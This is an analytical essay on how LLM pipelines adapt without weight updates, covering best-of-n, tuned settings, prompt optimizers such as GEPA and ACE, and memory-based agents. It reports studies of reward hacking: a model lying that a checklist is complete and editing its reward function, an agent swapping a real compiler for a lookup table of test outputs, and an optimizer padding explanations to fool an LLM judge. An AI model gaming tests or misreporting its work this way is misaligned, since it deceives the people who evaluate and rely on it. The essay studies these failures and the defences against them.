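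The cache saves the memo for each contract and returns it if the same contract comes back. If best-of-8 fills the cache in Wahi's five-output example, the cache holds the best output, c, exactly as often as a fresh best-of-8 would return it. Caching makes the answer repeatable but no better on average. If the program saves only memos that score at least 9, the scores determine what the cache returns next time. That cache meets all four conditions for contracts already processed but has no effect on new ones.

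Random notes pass the erase and copy tests, but shuffling the scores makes no difference because the scores never influenced the notes. A program that writes random notes could still adapt if it deleted each note that was followed by lower scores, because the surviving notes would then depend on the scores. AIDE² applies this kind of filter to a model's proposed rewrites, and kept 7 of 99 in its main run.

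When the provider has replaced the model, restoring Monday's files doesn't restore Monday's behaviour, and the old version may no longer be available for comparison. The company can prepare for this by keeping a second pipeline whose stored state never changes and running it on the same test contracts every day. If both pipelines' results change overnight, the cause lies outside the files. Wahi makes the related point that researchers should report changes to tools and permissions as part of the intervention. If a short edit gives an agent access to a folder that contains the answer key, it would be misleading to describe the result as the effect of a better prompt.

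Web posts are the hardest case because the state is on someone else's server. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that tries to increase engagement on Twitter. It may retrieve its earlier tweets and make them more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. The tweets remain after the call and enter a later prompt, so they are stored state even though the agent's owner keeps no file of them. If an agent retrieves only the text, without the likes or replies, it may just be imitating itself, in which case any trend is drift.

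Hiding the old tweets from the agent is an erase test, but it doesn't undo their effect on the audience. A fixed test input is hard to find when the system changes its own environment. Wang, Yuan and Zhao (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, study this problem in two simplified poker games and a set of multi-player simulations, where deploying an updated agent can change its environment. In 51 of 90 test cases, none of the updates the verifier rated best were among the best after deployment.

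### Selection, adaptation to a fixed scorer, and co-adaptation

An adapting pipeline can change the instructions for drafting, the instructions for judging, or both. Its stored state can be split into a drafting part a and a scoring part j, so that c = (a, j). Wahi distinguishes three processes by which parts feedback revises.

| Process | Drafting part a | Scoring part j | What can raise the average score over time |
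|---|---|---|---|
| Selection against a fixed scorer | Fixed | Fixed | Only chance or different inputs, as long as n stays the same |
| Adaptation to a fixed scorer | Revised | Fixed | Better memos, or memos that fit the judge's errors more closely |
| Co-adaptation | Revised | Revised | Either of these, or a more generous judge |

A defence against one process may do nothing about another. Capping n limits how often selection finds a rare exploit, but it doesn't help once the task prompt contains an instruction to use that exploit in every draft. Repairing the judge removes the reward for stock phrases, but the optimizer then adapts to the repaired judge's remaining errors.

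Co-adaptation also makes scores from different weeks hard to compare. If the average rises from 6 on Monday to 8 on Friday, the company can separate the effect of the memos from that of the judge by scoring both days' memos with both judge prompts:

| | Monday's judge | Friday's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's memos | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Friday's memos | 6.5 | 8.0 |

In this example, the memos account for half a point of the rise and the new judge for a point and a half. Even the half point may come from memos that appeal more to the judge without being better. The comparison is possible only if someone has saved the old versions. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends versioning each component separately from the reference used to evaluate it.

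### Refinement inside one conversation

The transcript that a chat application resends is stored state for as long as the conversation lasts. If a user complains that a memo is too long, later memos in the same conversation will probably be shorter. Pasting the transcript into a new chat should carry the preference over, but an empty chat starts without it. Refinement can therefore meet all four conditions within a conversation without affecting the next one.

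How long the state lasts determines how far an exploit can spread. Wahi points out that a misleading explanation from one refinement loop may affect only one answer, unlike a bad line in a shared prompt, which can affect many.

Researchers in 2024 introduced the term in-context reward hacking for exploits that develop this way, but they did not all define it the same way. Pan, Jones and colleagues use it for cases where a model pursues an objective at test time and creates harmful side effects, as in the Twitter example. They describe two ways this happens, output-refinement, where the model uses feedback to revise its output, and policy-refinement, where feedback changes how it acts in general. They argue that tests on a fixed set of questions miss both because the model's output never affects its later input.

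*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition closer to the one for the contract pipeline and measures quality by the grades people give using the judge's rubric.

Their experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. One model played both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. The author and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 series of essays per model. The researchers ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and again with GPT-4. Three human annotators then graded each essay, and none graded more than one essay from the same series.

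With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. After that, the judge's scores rose well above the annotators' scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still inflated, but the gap was smaller and the annotators' scores rose towards the end.

The experiment also included an erase test, in which a second judge with the same model and rubric scored each essay without seeing the conversation. With GPT-3.5, this judge's scores stayed close to the human ones. So the inflation came from the transcript, which had changed the judge's standards too. Because author and judge both changed during the conversation, the case is closer to co-adaptation than to adaptation to a fixed scorer.

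It's less clear that the change depended on the feedback. A judge that has just suggested improvements may give the revised essay a higher score whatever the author did with them. The experiment had no condition with shuffled scores and comments, which could have tested this. But when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the annotators' was no longer statistically significant, even though the judge still saw at least one earlier round. This counts against that explanation. Jane Pan and colleagues conclude that a shared context matters more than a long one. With only 23 essays per combination, though, there may still have been a gap.

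*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter et al., 2024) directly compared refinement with independent draws. In its main task, a user asks the model to check whether a list of preparations for an expensive experiment is complete. Some items assigned to the model are not done, and it is too late to do them. The model receives a reward of −1 for reporting this honestly and 1 for claiming that the list is complete, if necessary by editing the file. After a low score, the model sees its reward, reflects on how to do better and tries again in the same conversation.

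GPT-4o mini never found the dishonest solution in 10,000 independent attempts, but with reflection it did so in 2% of conversations. The difference is too big to come from extra attempts. With zero successes in 10,000, the true rate is probably at most about 0.03%, and ten fresh attempts at that rate would produce a success about 0.3% of the time. GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview had rates just above zero without reflection, and the highest rate with reflection was 97%.

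Best-of-n can only return an output the model has sampled, so on this task even best-of-10,000 would have found nothing with GPT-4o mini. Reflection adds each failed attempt to the next prompt, so outputs that were almost impossible before become likely.

The result is strong partly because the model cannot score well on this task honestly. The feedback therefore marks honest answers as wrong, whereas a real scorer would usually reward some honest work too. Unlike the conversations, the independent attempts include no score, no request to reflect and no earlier attempt to read. A run with reflection and random rewards would show how much of the effect came from the feedback. On the most serious task, where the model could edit its own reward function, reflection alone produced no successes.

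McKee-Reid and colleagues then trained GPT-4o mini on its successful attempts, which carried the discovered behaviour beyond the original conversation. In two of three training runs, the resulting model occasionally edited its reward function in a single attempt, without reflection. The training changed the weights, so this isn't adaptation in a frozen system. But saving the same attempts as examples in a shared prompt could also have carried them into later conversations.

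### Self-improving code agents in 2026

By 2026, researchers were studying agents that used far more capable models to revise programs over dozens of steps. The program is the stored state and usually lasts for one task, so these runs are longer versions of conversational refinement, usually checked against fixed tests.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* covers thousands of runs with three frontier models. The agents could see one set of evaluations, and the researchers kept another hidden. On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips, 73.8% of optimizations improved the visible score without improving the hidden one. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm contests, the share was 46.8%. It grew with run length, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Prompting the agents to criticize their own work cut the share by 17 to 19 percentage points in some KernelBench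 settings, but it had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench and made some settings worse.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 30 pieces of software, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. Nearly all the agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but longer searches did not reliably close the gap between their visible and hidden scores.

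In one run, an agent that was supposed to build a C compiler first wrote a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. During refinement, the agent wrote an exploit, a 2,900-line table of ready-made outputs for the visible test programs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the table over the compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

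Zhao and colleagues treat any gap between visible and hidden results as reward hacking, which is too broad. Most of the failures they inspected were programs that looked like genuine attempts but whose parts didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its features couldn't share information. The visible score hides this serious defect, but an agent that wasn't good enough to build the whole system would leave the same gap without trying to game the tests.

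The AIDE² experiment is different because the revised state is the agent's own code, which carries over to new tasks. The model inside the agent stayed fixed, and the agent could not see the hidden scores behind its grade. Over eight days, the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Some rise is likely even if the rewrites are useless, since the program keeps the highest of many noisy grades. But the final agent also beat the original on four outside benchmarks that were not used in the selection. This comparison works like a copy test and shows that the rewritten code is a real improvement.

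Reward hacking also fell when the researchers had the agents speed up small programs for graphics chips and then checked whether the speedups held inside a full training program. It fell from 55% to 32% of the 38 cases (about 21 to 12), although the grade didn't measure it. With so few cases, the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, adaptation to a fixed scorer doesn't have to increase hacking when the agent can't see the scores used to choose which version to keep.

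The main experiments don't include a run with shuffled grades, which would show how much the grades contributed. Claude Opus 4.7 did the rewriting, and a model that strong might have improved a deliberately simple agent without any feedback, much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved prompts without data.

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models write programs to play Atari games, along with tests to judge those programs, and revise both over ten rounds. Across 35 combinations of model and game, every final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, yet 15 of them played worse than choosing moves at random.

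To protect against this, the researchers added a hidden audit that compares each new program with the current one. If A is the audit score and δ a small tolerance, the system accepts a new version only when

A(new) ≥ A(current) − δ

Otherwise it restores the old program together with its old tests. The agent learns only whether the system accepted its version.

On the game Breakout, with four models and equal numbers of proposals, the average final score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with the audit. A gate that could also reject new versions, but relied on the agent's own tests, reached 13.9. Most of the gain in this comparison therefore came from being able to keep the old version, and relatively little from the audit's outside evidence. The audit had a clearer advantage in a larger comparison, but the numbers of proposals there were not equal.

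The audit can also be wrong. In one run, it accepted a new program whose audit score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2, but its final evaluation score fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

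## Tuned settings that persist between calls

The contract pipeline's settings file holds a few numbers that affect every later review. These include n, the number of drafts per contract, and the selection temperature, which controls how strictly the program prefers high scores (it is the inverse of λ in soft best-of-n). An acceptance threshold might make the program hand a contract to a lawyer if no memo scores at least 7, and a retrieval count sets how many old notes go into a drafting prompt.

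An engineer can tune n, the number of drafts, by trying 4, 8 and 16 on last month's contracts and storing the value that does best. Feedback from those contracts then affects every later one, even if nobody changes n again. A script that repeats the comparison every Sunday can update n each week. If she instead sets n = 8 because the budget covers eight drafts, the pipeline hasn't adapted, since no score influenced the choice. Wahi lists a tuned selection temperature among the things that may carry information from call to call.

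Systems that re-tune their settings usually change other things too, unlike the five-output example, where only n changes. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses one such system, EvoTest (2025), for comparison. EvoTest also rewrites its prompt and updates a memory, so nobody can credit its gains to the tuned settings alone.

### Tuning on the score or on quality

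Suppose a script can set n, the number of drafts, to any value up to 100 and stores the value with the highest average proxy score. That average rises with every extra draft, so the script stores n = 100. Task quality is then 0.290, lower than the untouched model's 0.309. A second script, which has labels for task quality, stores n = 8 and gets 0.680.

The first script would have stored 100 with almost any scorer, because the best of 100 scores is on average at least as high as the best of 8. Wahi also defines a scorer, proxy B, that gives its top score of 0.90 to output a, which is worthless and also the most common output. With proxy B, quality falls from the second draft onwards.

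| Scorer | n tuned on proxy score | Task quality | n tuned on task quality | Task quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 100 | 0.290 | 8 | 0.680 |
| Proxy B | 100 | 0.000 | 1 | 0.309 |

The quality labels lead to different settings for the two scorers and turn selection off for proxy B, while the proxy scores lead to the same setting for both. Strictly, then, the first script fails the second condition for adaptation, because it would have moved n to its cap even if the scores had been different. The same happens with λ in soft best-of-n, because a larger λ never lowers the expected proxy score. Subtracting a penalty for each draft would make the script stop earlier, but the stopping point would depend on the penalty and the scores, not on the quality of the memos.

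Feedback does affect the choice of retrieval count, because adding more notes to a prompt can raise or lower the score.

### How HedgeTune finds n

HedgeTune, the tuning procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, chooses n using quality labels. It works in four steps:

1. Collect a sample of outputs, each with a proxy score and a true-quality score.
2. Replace each proxy score with its quantile u, the share of the sample that it beats.
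3. For a trial value of n, estimate how expected quality would change if n were slightly larger.
4. Find the n at which this change is zero, and round it to a whole number.

The third step uses the fact that best-of-n returns an output at quantile u with density n·u^(n−1). If r(u) is the average true quality at that quantile, the slope of expected quality is

dQ/dn = ∫ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du

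The factor 1 + n ln u is positive only when u is above e^(−1/n), which is about 0.88 at n = 8. Raising n from 8 therefore moves probability from the lower 88% of the ranking to the top 12%. This improves quality if the outputs that gain probability are better than those that lose it. In the five-output example with proxy A, the slope reaches zero at n ≈ 8.04, so HedgeTune stores 8.

The procedure needs no access to the language model, and one labelled sample is enough to evaluate every n. The procedure can also tune λ for a fixed n. At the best λ, quality and quantile have zero covariance among the outputs the pipeline returns, so higher-ranked outputs no longer tend to be better.

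Khalaf and colleagues also use HedgeTune on a variant called Best-of-Poisson, in which the number of drafts for each task is one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The stored setting is μ, which can be fractional. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variant's KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average score.

Getting the quality labels is the difficult part. Khalaf and colleagues call the need for true-quality scores a main limitation, though HedgeTune uses them only for a "one-time calibration". They suggest getting the scores from a judge model or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. But if the labels come from a second model, HedgeTune finds the best n according to that model, and any error the two scorers share affects the stored setting. The contract company would do better to have a lawyer grade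 the sample.

The sample also has to be large enough to include the rare outputs that lower quality when n is large. With 50 labelled outputs from the five-output model, there is a 13% chance that neither d nor e appears. If both are missing, quality rises with the score across the other three outputs, so HedgeTune finds no peak and sets n to its cap of 100. With 100 labelled outputs, the chance of missing both is below 2%.

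HedgeTune can also go wrong when quality has several turning points, as in the cubic counterexample to Khalaf and colleagues' theorem. It looks for an n where the slope is zero, so it could store one at the bottom of a dip instead of a peak. Estimating quality for every n up to the cap and keeping the best n would be safer and would need no extra labels.

A one-time calibration adapts the pipeline only once. Afterwards n stays at 8 even if the provider replaces the model or the legal team rewrites the rubric, though either change could shift the best value of n.

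### How much a setting can carry

A choice among K values holds at most log₂ K bits. A choice among 16 settings holds up to 4 bits, and a whole number from 1 to 100 holds up to about 6.6. The proxy-tuned n in the example could hold about 6.6 bits of feedback but carries almost none, because the result was known beforehand.

This capacity also limits how misleading the tuning results can be. If the engineer tries 16 settings on 50 contracts and keeps the one with the highest average, part of its lead is luck, which is the winner's curse again. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a general limit on the effect. For averages over m independent cases, the expected overestimate is at most

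σ · √(2I/m)

Here σ measures the noise in a single score, and it is at most 1/2 when scores lie between 0 and 1. I is the mutual information between the choice and the measured averages, meaning how much the choice depends on the results, noise included. It cannot exceed ln K, which is log₂ K bits expressed in natural-log units. Putting these values in gives

expected overestimate ≤ √(2 ln K) / (2√m)

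For K = 16 and m = 50, the limit is about 0.17, so a setting that averaged 0.80 during tuning might average only 0.63 on new contracts. The real overestimate can come fairly close to the limit. If all 16 settings pass half of all contracts and their results are independent, the winner looks about 0.125 better than it is. In practice the settings are tested on the same contracts, so their results are partly correlated and the overestimate is smaller. It also shrinks when one setting is clearly best, because noise then rarely changes the choice. The engineer needs about 555 contracts to bring the limit down to 0.05.

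Tuning repeatedly on the same contracts makes this worse. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) give hyperparameter tuning as a prominent example of reusing held-out test data. They point out that if k bits describe all the earlier results, those results can lead to at most 2^k different next steps. Suppose the engineer picks one of 16 options every week, and each week's options depend on earlier results. After ten weeks, she could have reached any of 16^10 settings, and the limit has grown from 0.17 to 0.53. The limit stays at 0.17 if she keeps rescoring the same 16 options on the same 50 contracts.

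One defence is to reveal less information. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, sums up the research as showing that limiting the information from earlier stages also limits the bias in later ones. Thresholdout, a procedure Dwork and colleagues built on this idea, compares a result on the tuning data with the result on a protected set. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that. Otherwise, the analyst receives a number with noise added. The hidden audit that Guo and colleagues used for Atari programs also revealed little, since its ten accept-or-reject answers carried at most ten bits.

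None of this protects against a bad scorer, because the limit only concerns whether the score the engineer tunes on will be as high on new cases. With n = 100 in the five-output example, new tasks score exactly as high as expected from tuning, although quality is below that of the untouched model. Wahi likewise notes that testing on new inputs can reveal that a system has memorized its test cases, but can miss a shortcut that works on every input if the same biased judge does the scoring.

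### The same calculation for a prompt

For a prompt of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, K is 100,000^200, or about 3,300 bits. With 50 contracts, the limit on the overestimate is then 4.8. Scores run from 0 to 1, so an overestimate can never exceed 1, and the limit is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out. Bringing it back down to 0.17 would take about 41,500 contracts.

The limit counts every string of 200 tokens as a possible choice, including gibberish that no optimizer would write, so a vacuous limit is not evidence that an optimized prompt will fail on new cases. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) uses a language model's probability for the prompt instead of the raw count. This replaces ln K with −ln P(prompt), which gives natural-sounding prompts tighter guarantees.

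Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, found that this still gave vacuous limits with fewer than about 1,000 examples. They improved the limits by first giving the language model a short description of the task, which makes relevant prompts more probable. On a hate-speech dataset, with at most 160 test examples per prompt, their optimizer chose "Is this hate speech?". Its −ln P was 17.4, compared with a ln K of about 2,300 for the 200-token prompts. This guaranteed, with 90% confidence, an error rate of at most 46.8%. The measured error on separate test data was 11.2%.

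So a guarantee is possible, but this one is for a four-word prompt and is only slightly better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no task. A longer prompt that the optimizer chose for accuracy alone had a vacuous error limit of 163%, yet its test error was only 14.1%.

### What "without weight updates" leaves out

Papers on agents often advertise learning without weight updates. The phrase is clear enough when only n changes, but less so when the stored numbers are the weights of a second neural network.

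In *Memento*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a research agent in which GPT-4.1 plans the work and a second OpenAI model carries it out. After each task, the program stores the task, the plan and whether it succeeded. On a new task, it retrieves a few of these cases and adds them to the planner's prompt. The simpler version retrieves the cases whose tasks are most similar to the new one. The other version uses a small two-layer network to estimate the probability that each case will help with the new task, and retrieves those with the highest estimates.

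That small network learns from success labels. If r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and Q is the network's estimate, training reduces the loss

−r ln Q(s, c) − (1 − r) ln(1 − Q(s, c))

by gradient descent, the same kind of procedure that trains large models. The abstract promises "continuous, real-time learning without gradient updates", which is true of the language models and false of the selector. The selector's parameters are part of the agent's stored state, because they lie outside the language model.

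The trained selector didn't contribute much to accuracy when Zhou and colleagues ran the agent five times through a collection of about 3,200 factual questions.

| Version | Pass 1 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No stored cases | 78.65 | 84.47 |
| Cases chosen by similarity | 79.84 | 84.85 |
| Cases chosen by the trained selector | 80.46 | 85.44 |

The selector beat plain similarity by 0.6 to 1.0 points on every pass. All three versions improved by 5 to 6 points, including the one without stored cases, so the improvement is not evidence that the case memory was learning. It may come from repeated attempts at the same questions. The differences between the versions are better evidence, and they were small by the fifth pass.

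Memento also tunes the number of cases to retrieve. Its average score for word overlap with the correct answers, out of 100, was 59.9 with no cases, 63.6 with one, 64.5 with four, and about 64 with eight, sixteen or thirty-two. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a small, high-quality memory is best. The first case clearly helps, but the evidence for four is weak. With seven values and about 3,200 questions, the limit on the overestimate from picking the best value is 1.7 points, while scores for one to thirty-two cases differ by only 0.9 points. The true overestimate is probably smaller because every value was tested on the same questions, but testing on a new set would have settled the matter.

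Li and colleagues have no second network to train. Their method, JitRL, changes the probabilities of the agent's next action directly. After each attempt at a task, a language model acting as evaluator rewards every step. The program then stores the situation, the action and the return, which is the total later reward with distant rewards counting for less. When the agent reaches a similar situation, the program retrieves the closest records and computes an advantage A for each candidate action: the average return after that action minus the average return over all the retrieved records. It then adjusts the model's raw score z:

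z′ = z + β · A

The setting β controls how strongly the records count. An action with no record sometimes gets a bonus so that the agent tries it.

In one web task, the agent had to find customer reviews in a shop's administration pages. The model's raw scores were 0.90 for clicking "Catalog" and 0.70 for clicking "Marketing", where the reviews were. The stored records lowered the "Catalog" score to 0.40 and raised the "Marketing" score to 1.40. If those were the only two options, the probability of the right click would rise from 45% to 73%.

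JitRL's adjustment multiplies each action's original probability by exp(βA), just as soft best-of-n with very many draws multiplies an output's probability by exp(λR̂). The scorer in soft best-of-n stays the same from task to task, whereas A changes as records accumulate, so the same β produces different behaviour over time. Li and colleagues prove that this adjustment gives the best trade-off between expected advantage and KL divergence from the original model. Training often aims for the same trade-off by changing the weights, so behaviour can change substantially even when the weights stay fixed.

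On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, JitRL succeeded on 51.4% of tasks at the fifth attempt, compared with 36.3% for the same model without memory. It also beat WebRL, an agent with trained weights, by 60.0% to 46.1% on a subset of the tasks. But JitRL used Gemini 2.5 Flash and WebRL used Llama 3.1 70B, so the difference could be due to the model as well as the method.

A more informative experiment put the same retrieved records in the model's prompt as text instead of using them to adjust the scores. Average success on the shop-administration tasks was 39.5% without records, 48.4% with the records in the prompt and 52.3% with adjusted scores. On a Reddit-like forum, the rates were 39.6%, 54.6% and 57.6%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the stored information, and the rest from how the program applies it.

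JitRL also has a retrieval count, and values between 8 and 14 worked best in two text-adventure games. Retrieving fewer records makes the averages noisy, and retrieving more brings in situations that have little to do with the current one. In Memento, where each case takes up space in the prompt, the best value was four. A count tuned for one system may therefore be wrong for another.

Like best-of-n, JitRL can only choose among actions that the model proposes. Li and colleagues also warn that JitRL depends on the evaluator. If the evaluator rewards a useless click, the program stores a high return for it, and the click becomes more likely in every similar situation until enough bad results bring the average down.

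## Task prompts rewritten from feedback

A task prompt can state reasons, whereas a tuned n can record only that eight drafts work better than sixteen. If the contract pipeline keeps missing renewal terms in the schedules at the back of an agreement, an optimizer can add a line about schedules to the drafting instructions, which then apply to every later draft.

In the simplest version, a language model reads some failures and rewrites the prompt. But a rewrite that corrects errors on three contracts may cause errors on ten others, and a long series of rewrites may lose what the early ones added. To address these problems, GEPA (2025) tests whole prompts against one another, while ACE (2025) adds short entries to a growing list.

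### How GEPA evolves a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start with a pipeline whose prompts contain almost nothing. One search step began with "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." They divide the data into a feedback set, a validation set and a test set. GEPA scores the starting prompt on every validation case, then repeats these steps until it has used up its budget of rollouts (complete runs of the pipeline, each with a score):

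1. Run: choose a prompt from the pool and run the pipeline on three cases from the feedback set.
2. Reflect: collect the trace, meaning the model's inputs, reasoning and outputs, along with the score and any comments from the scorer, such as a compiler error or a list of documents the search missed. A language model reads all this to work out what went wrong.
3. Propose: the same model writes new instructions for one of the pipeline's calls.
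4. Test: run the new version on the same three cases, and discard it unless the average score rises.
5. Keep: score a surviving version on every validation case and add it to the pool.

At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

The model adds information from experience when it writes the new instructions. GEPA prompts it to include all the "niche and domain specific factual information" it can find, because the information may not be available later. By the end, the search prompt had grown to about a page. It included advice to look for documents that the first search could not have found, such as by searching for the population of the whole Madeira archipelago when the first result covered only one parish.

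The choice of which prompt to revise next also matters. Suppose three prompts have these validation scores:

| Prompt | Contract 1 | Contract 2 | Contract 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5 | 6.0 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6.7 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.0 |

B dominates C, meaning it scores at least as high on every contract and higher on some, so GEPA stops building on C. It keeps A, despite its lower average, because A has the best score on contract 1. It then picks B to revise two-thirds of the time and A one-third of the time, in proportion to the number of contracts each one leads. An optimizer that always revised the prompt with the highest average would never build on what A does right on contract 1.

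With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, always revising the best prompt raised scores by an average of 6.1 points across four tasks, while GEPA's rule raised them by 12.4. But a prompt can lead on a case because the scorer overrated its output, and GEPA will keep building on that prompt too.

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks, covering questions that need several searches, fact checking, precise instructions, privacy and two kinds of mathematics. They compared it with three other prompt optimizers, MIPROv2, Trace and TextGrad, and with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the weights. These are average test scores:

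| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | not tested |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| Trace | not tested | 56.3 |
| TextGrad | not tested | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, and GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, a set of competition maths problems, by 38.0 to 32.0. In most of the comparisons, GRPO trained only a small set of added parameters, but GEPA kept a similar lead on a fact-checking task when GRPO trained all the weights.

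The 12-point lead over MIPROv2 on AIME-2025 reported in GEPA's abstract is correct for Qwen3 8B, but MIPROv2 had lowered the model's score from 27.3 to 20.0. GEPA improved on the starting prompt by 4.7 points, or 7 more correct answers out of 150 (30 problems, five attempts each). When GEPA used an optional step that combines prompts from different branches of the search, Qwen3 8B scored 28.2 on the instruction-following benchmark, below the starting prompt's 36.9.

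In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini the unchanged prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B. The average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 mini itself. Most of the gain therefore transferred to a model with different weights through the prompt text alone.

### Context collapse

GEPA's prompts stay fairly short, but other methods let the model keep a long file of advice and rewrite it after every task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tracked one of these methods, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps for email, payments and music.

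At step 60, the file held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the file in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any file. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse and attribute it to a model's tendency to compress a long text when it has to rewrite all of it.

No score had shown that the deleted advice was bad, so its deletion counts as drift under the four conditions. This is a single case, and the paper doesn't report how often it happens. The file's 18,282 tokens of advice had also raised accuracy by only three points.

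### ACE's generator, reflector and curator

ACE, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, never asks a model to rewrite the whole file. The file, which they call a playbook, is a list of short entries. Each entry has an identifier, a piece of advice, and counters for how often it helped or did harm. For each training task, three model calls play different roles:

1. The generator attempts the task with the playbook in its prompt and marks which entries helped or misled it.
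2. The reflector reads the attempt and its outcome, including the correct answer if there is one, and extracts lessons. It can revise them up to five times.
3. The curator turns the lessons into a few new or corrected entries.

Ordinary code then adds the new entries, updates the counters, merges entries that mean nearly the same thing, and prunes the list if it gets too long. The same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, plays all three roles, so the knowledge doesn't come from a stronger model.

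On AppWorld's normal test tasks, the agent averaged 53.3 without a playbook, 56.9 when ACE fully rewrote the playbook, and 70.3 when ACE made small updates. Most of the gain thus depended on keeping the old entries unchanged.

In the main comparison, each method first worked through training tasks, and its final text stayed fixed during the test. The finance column averages scores on two benchmarks, one on labelling figures in company filings (FiNER) and one on financial calculations.

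| Method | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| No added context | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| GEPA | 46.4 | 72.5 |
| ACE, with correct answers | 59.4 | 81.9 |
| ACE, without correct answers | 57.2 | 77.1 |

ACE can also keep updating the playbook during the test, after each answer. On AppWorld, it scored 59.5 this way, against 51.9 for Dynamic Cheatsheet, but a later table shows that ACE started the test with a playbook from earlier training. When it started with an empty playbook, it scored 56.1. If Dynamic Cheatsheet also started from nothing, ACE's lead in a like-for-like comparison is 4.2 points, not 7.6.

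ACE can work without correct answers on AppWorld because code that fails to run provides useful feedback. Labelling company filings, the task in FiNER, provides no such feedback. When ACE updated its playbook during the FiNER test, it scored 76.7 with correct answers and 67.3 without them, compared with 70.7 for the model alone. Only the feedback differed between the two ACE runs, so this is better evidence of adaptation than a before-and-after comparison. In the experiment by Melcer and colleagues, by contrast, wrong answers did no clear harm. The difference may be because their optimizer mostly wrote general advice, while ACE stores specific rules that can be wrong.

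Zhang and colleagues also replaced the reflector at regular intervals with one instructed to give harmful advice. Accuracy on FiNER was 78.3 with no harmful advice, 76.1 when it came at every fifth step, and 66.7 when it came at every step. The playbook can evidently tolerate a fair amount of bad advice. Errors from a biased judge may be harder to tolerate, because they all push in the same direction.

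### What GEPA tests and ACE doesn't

ACE needs much less computation than GEPA. Zhang and colleagues support this with rollout counts, but ACE needs 75% fewer rollouts in one table and 43% more in another, apparently because the tables count different things. Token counts are easier to compare. On AppWorld, GEPA read 204 million input tokens during optimization and ACE read 39 million. Most of the difference comes from the 139 million tokens GEPA used to score candidate prompts on validation cases, a test that ACE skips. Without that test, a wrong lesson can enter ACE's playbook and stay there until a later correction or the pruning step removes it.

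Each method looks best in the paper that introduced it. GEPA gained about 10 to 12 points in the experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, but only 3 to 4 in the main comparisons by Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues argue that AppWorld and finance need many specific rules, which a short prompt leaves out, but they concede that some tasks suit short instructions better. On a benchmark of database queries, ACE and GEPA scored almost the same, at 52.9 and 52.2. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that its newer method beats ACE, training 13.6 times faster with 4.8 times fewer rollouts.

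### An exploit that applies to every input

GEPA accepts a prompt edit if the score rises, so it also accepts lines that raise the score by exploiting flaws in the scorer without improving the work. An accepted line then applies to every input.

Suppose that under the old prompt, one memo in 200 is full of stock phrases. Best-of-8 would then return such a memo for about 39 contracts in every 1,000. If a new instruction makes the model write this way 90% of the time, the number rises to about 900, even with a single draft per contract. A prompt optimizer only has to find the exploit once because the new instruction applies to every contract, while best-of-n has to sample it again each time.

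In the vocabulary case from Wahi's field report, the compliance test suites separately mark whether the system classified the clause correctly, whether it quoted the right passage, and whether its explanation agreed with the human reviewer's. The language model that judged the explanations gave too much weight to certain standard terms, and the optimizer added an instruction to wrap every explanation in boilerplate containing them. That instruction alone raised the share of accepted explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system got no better at finding defects.

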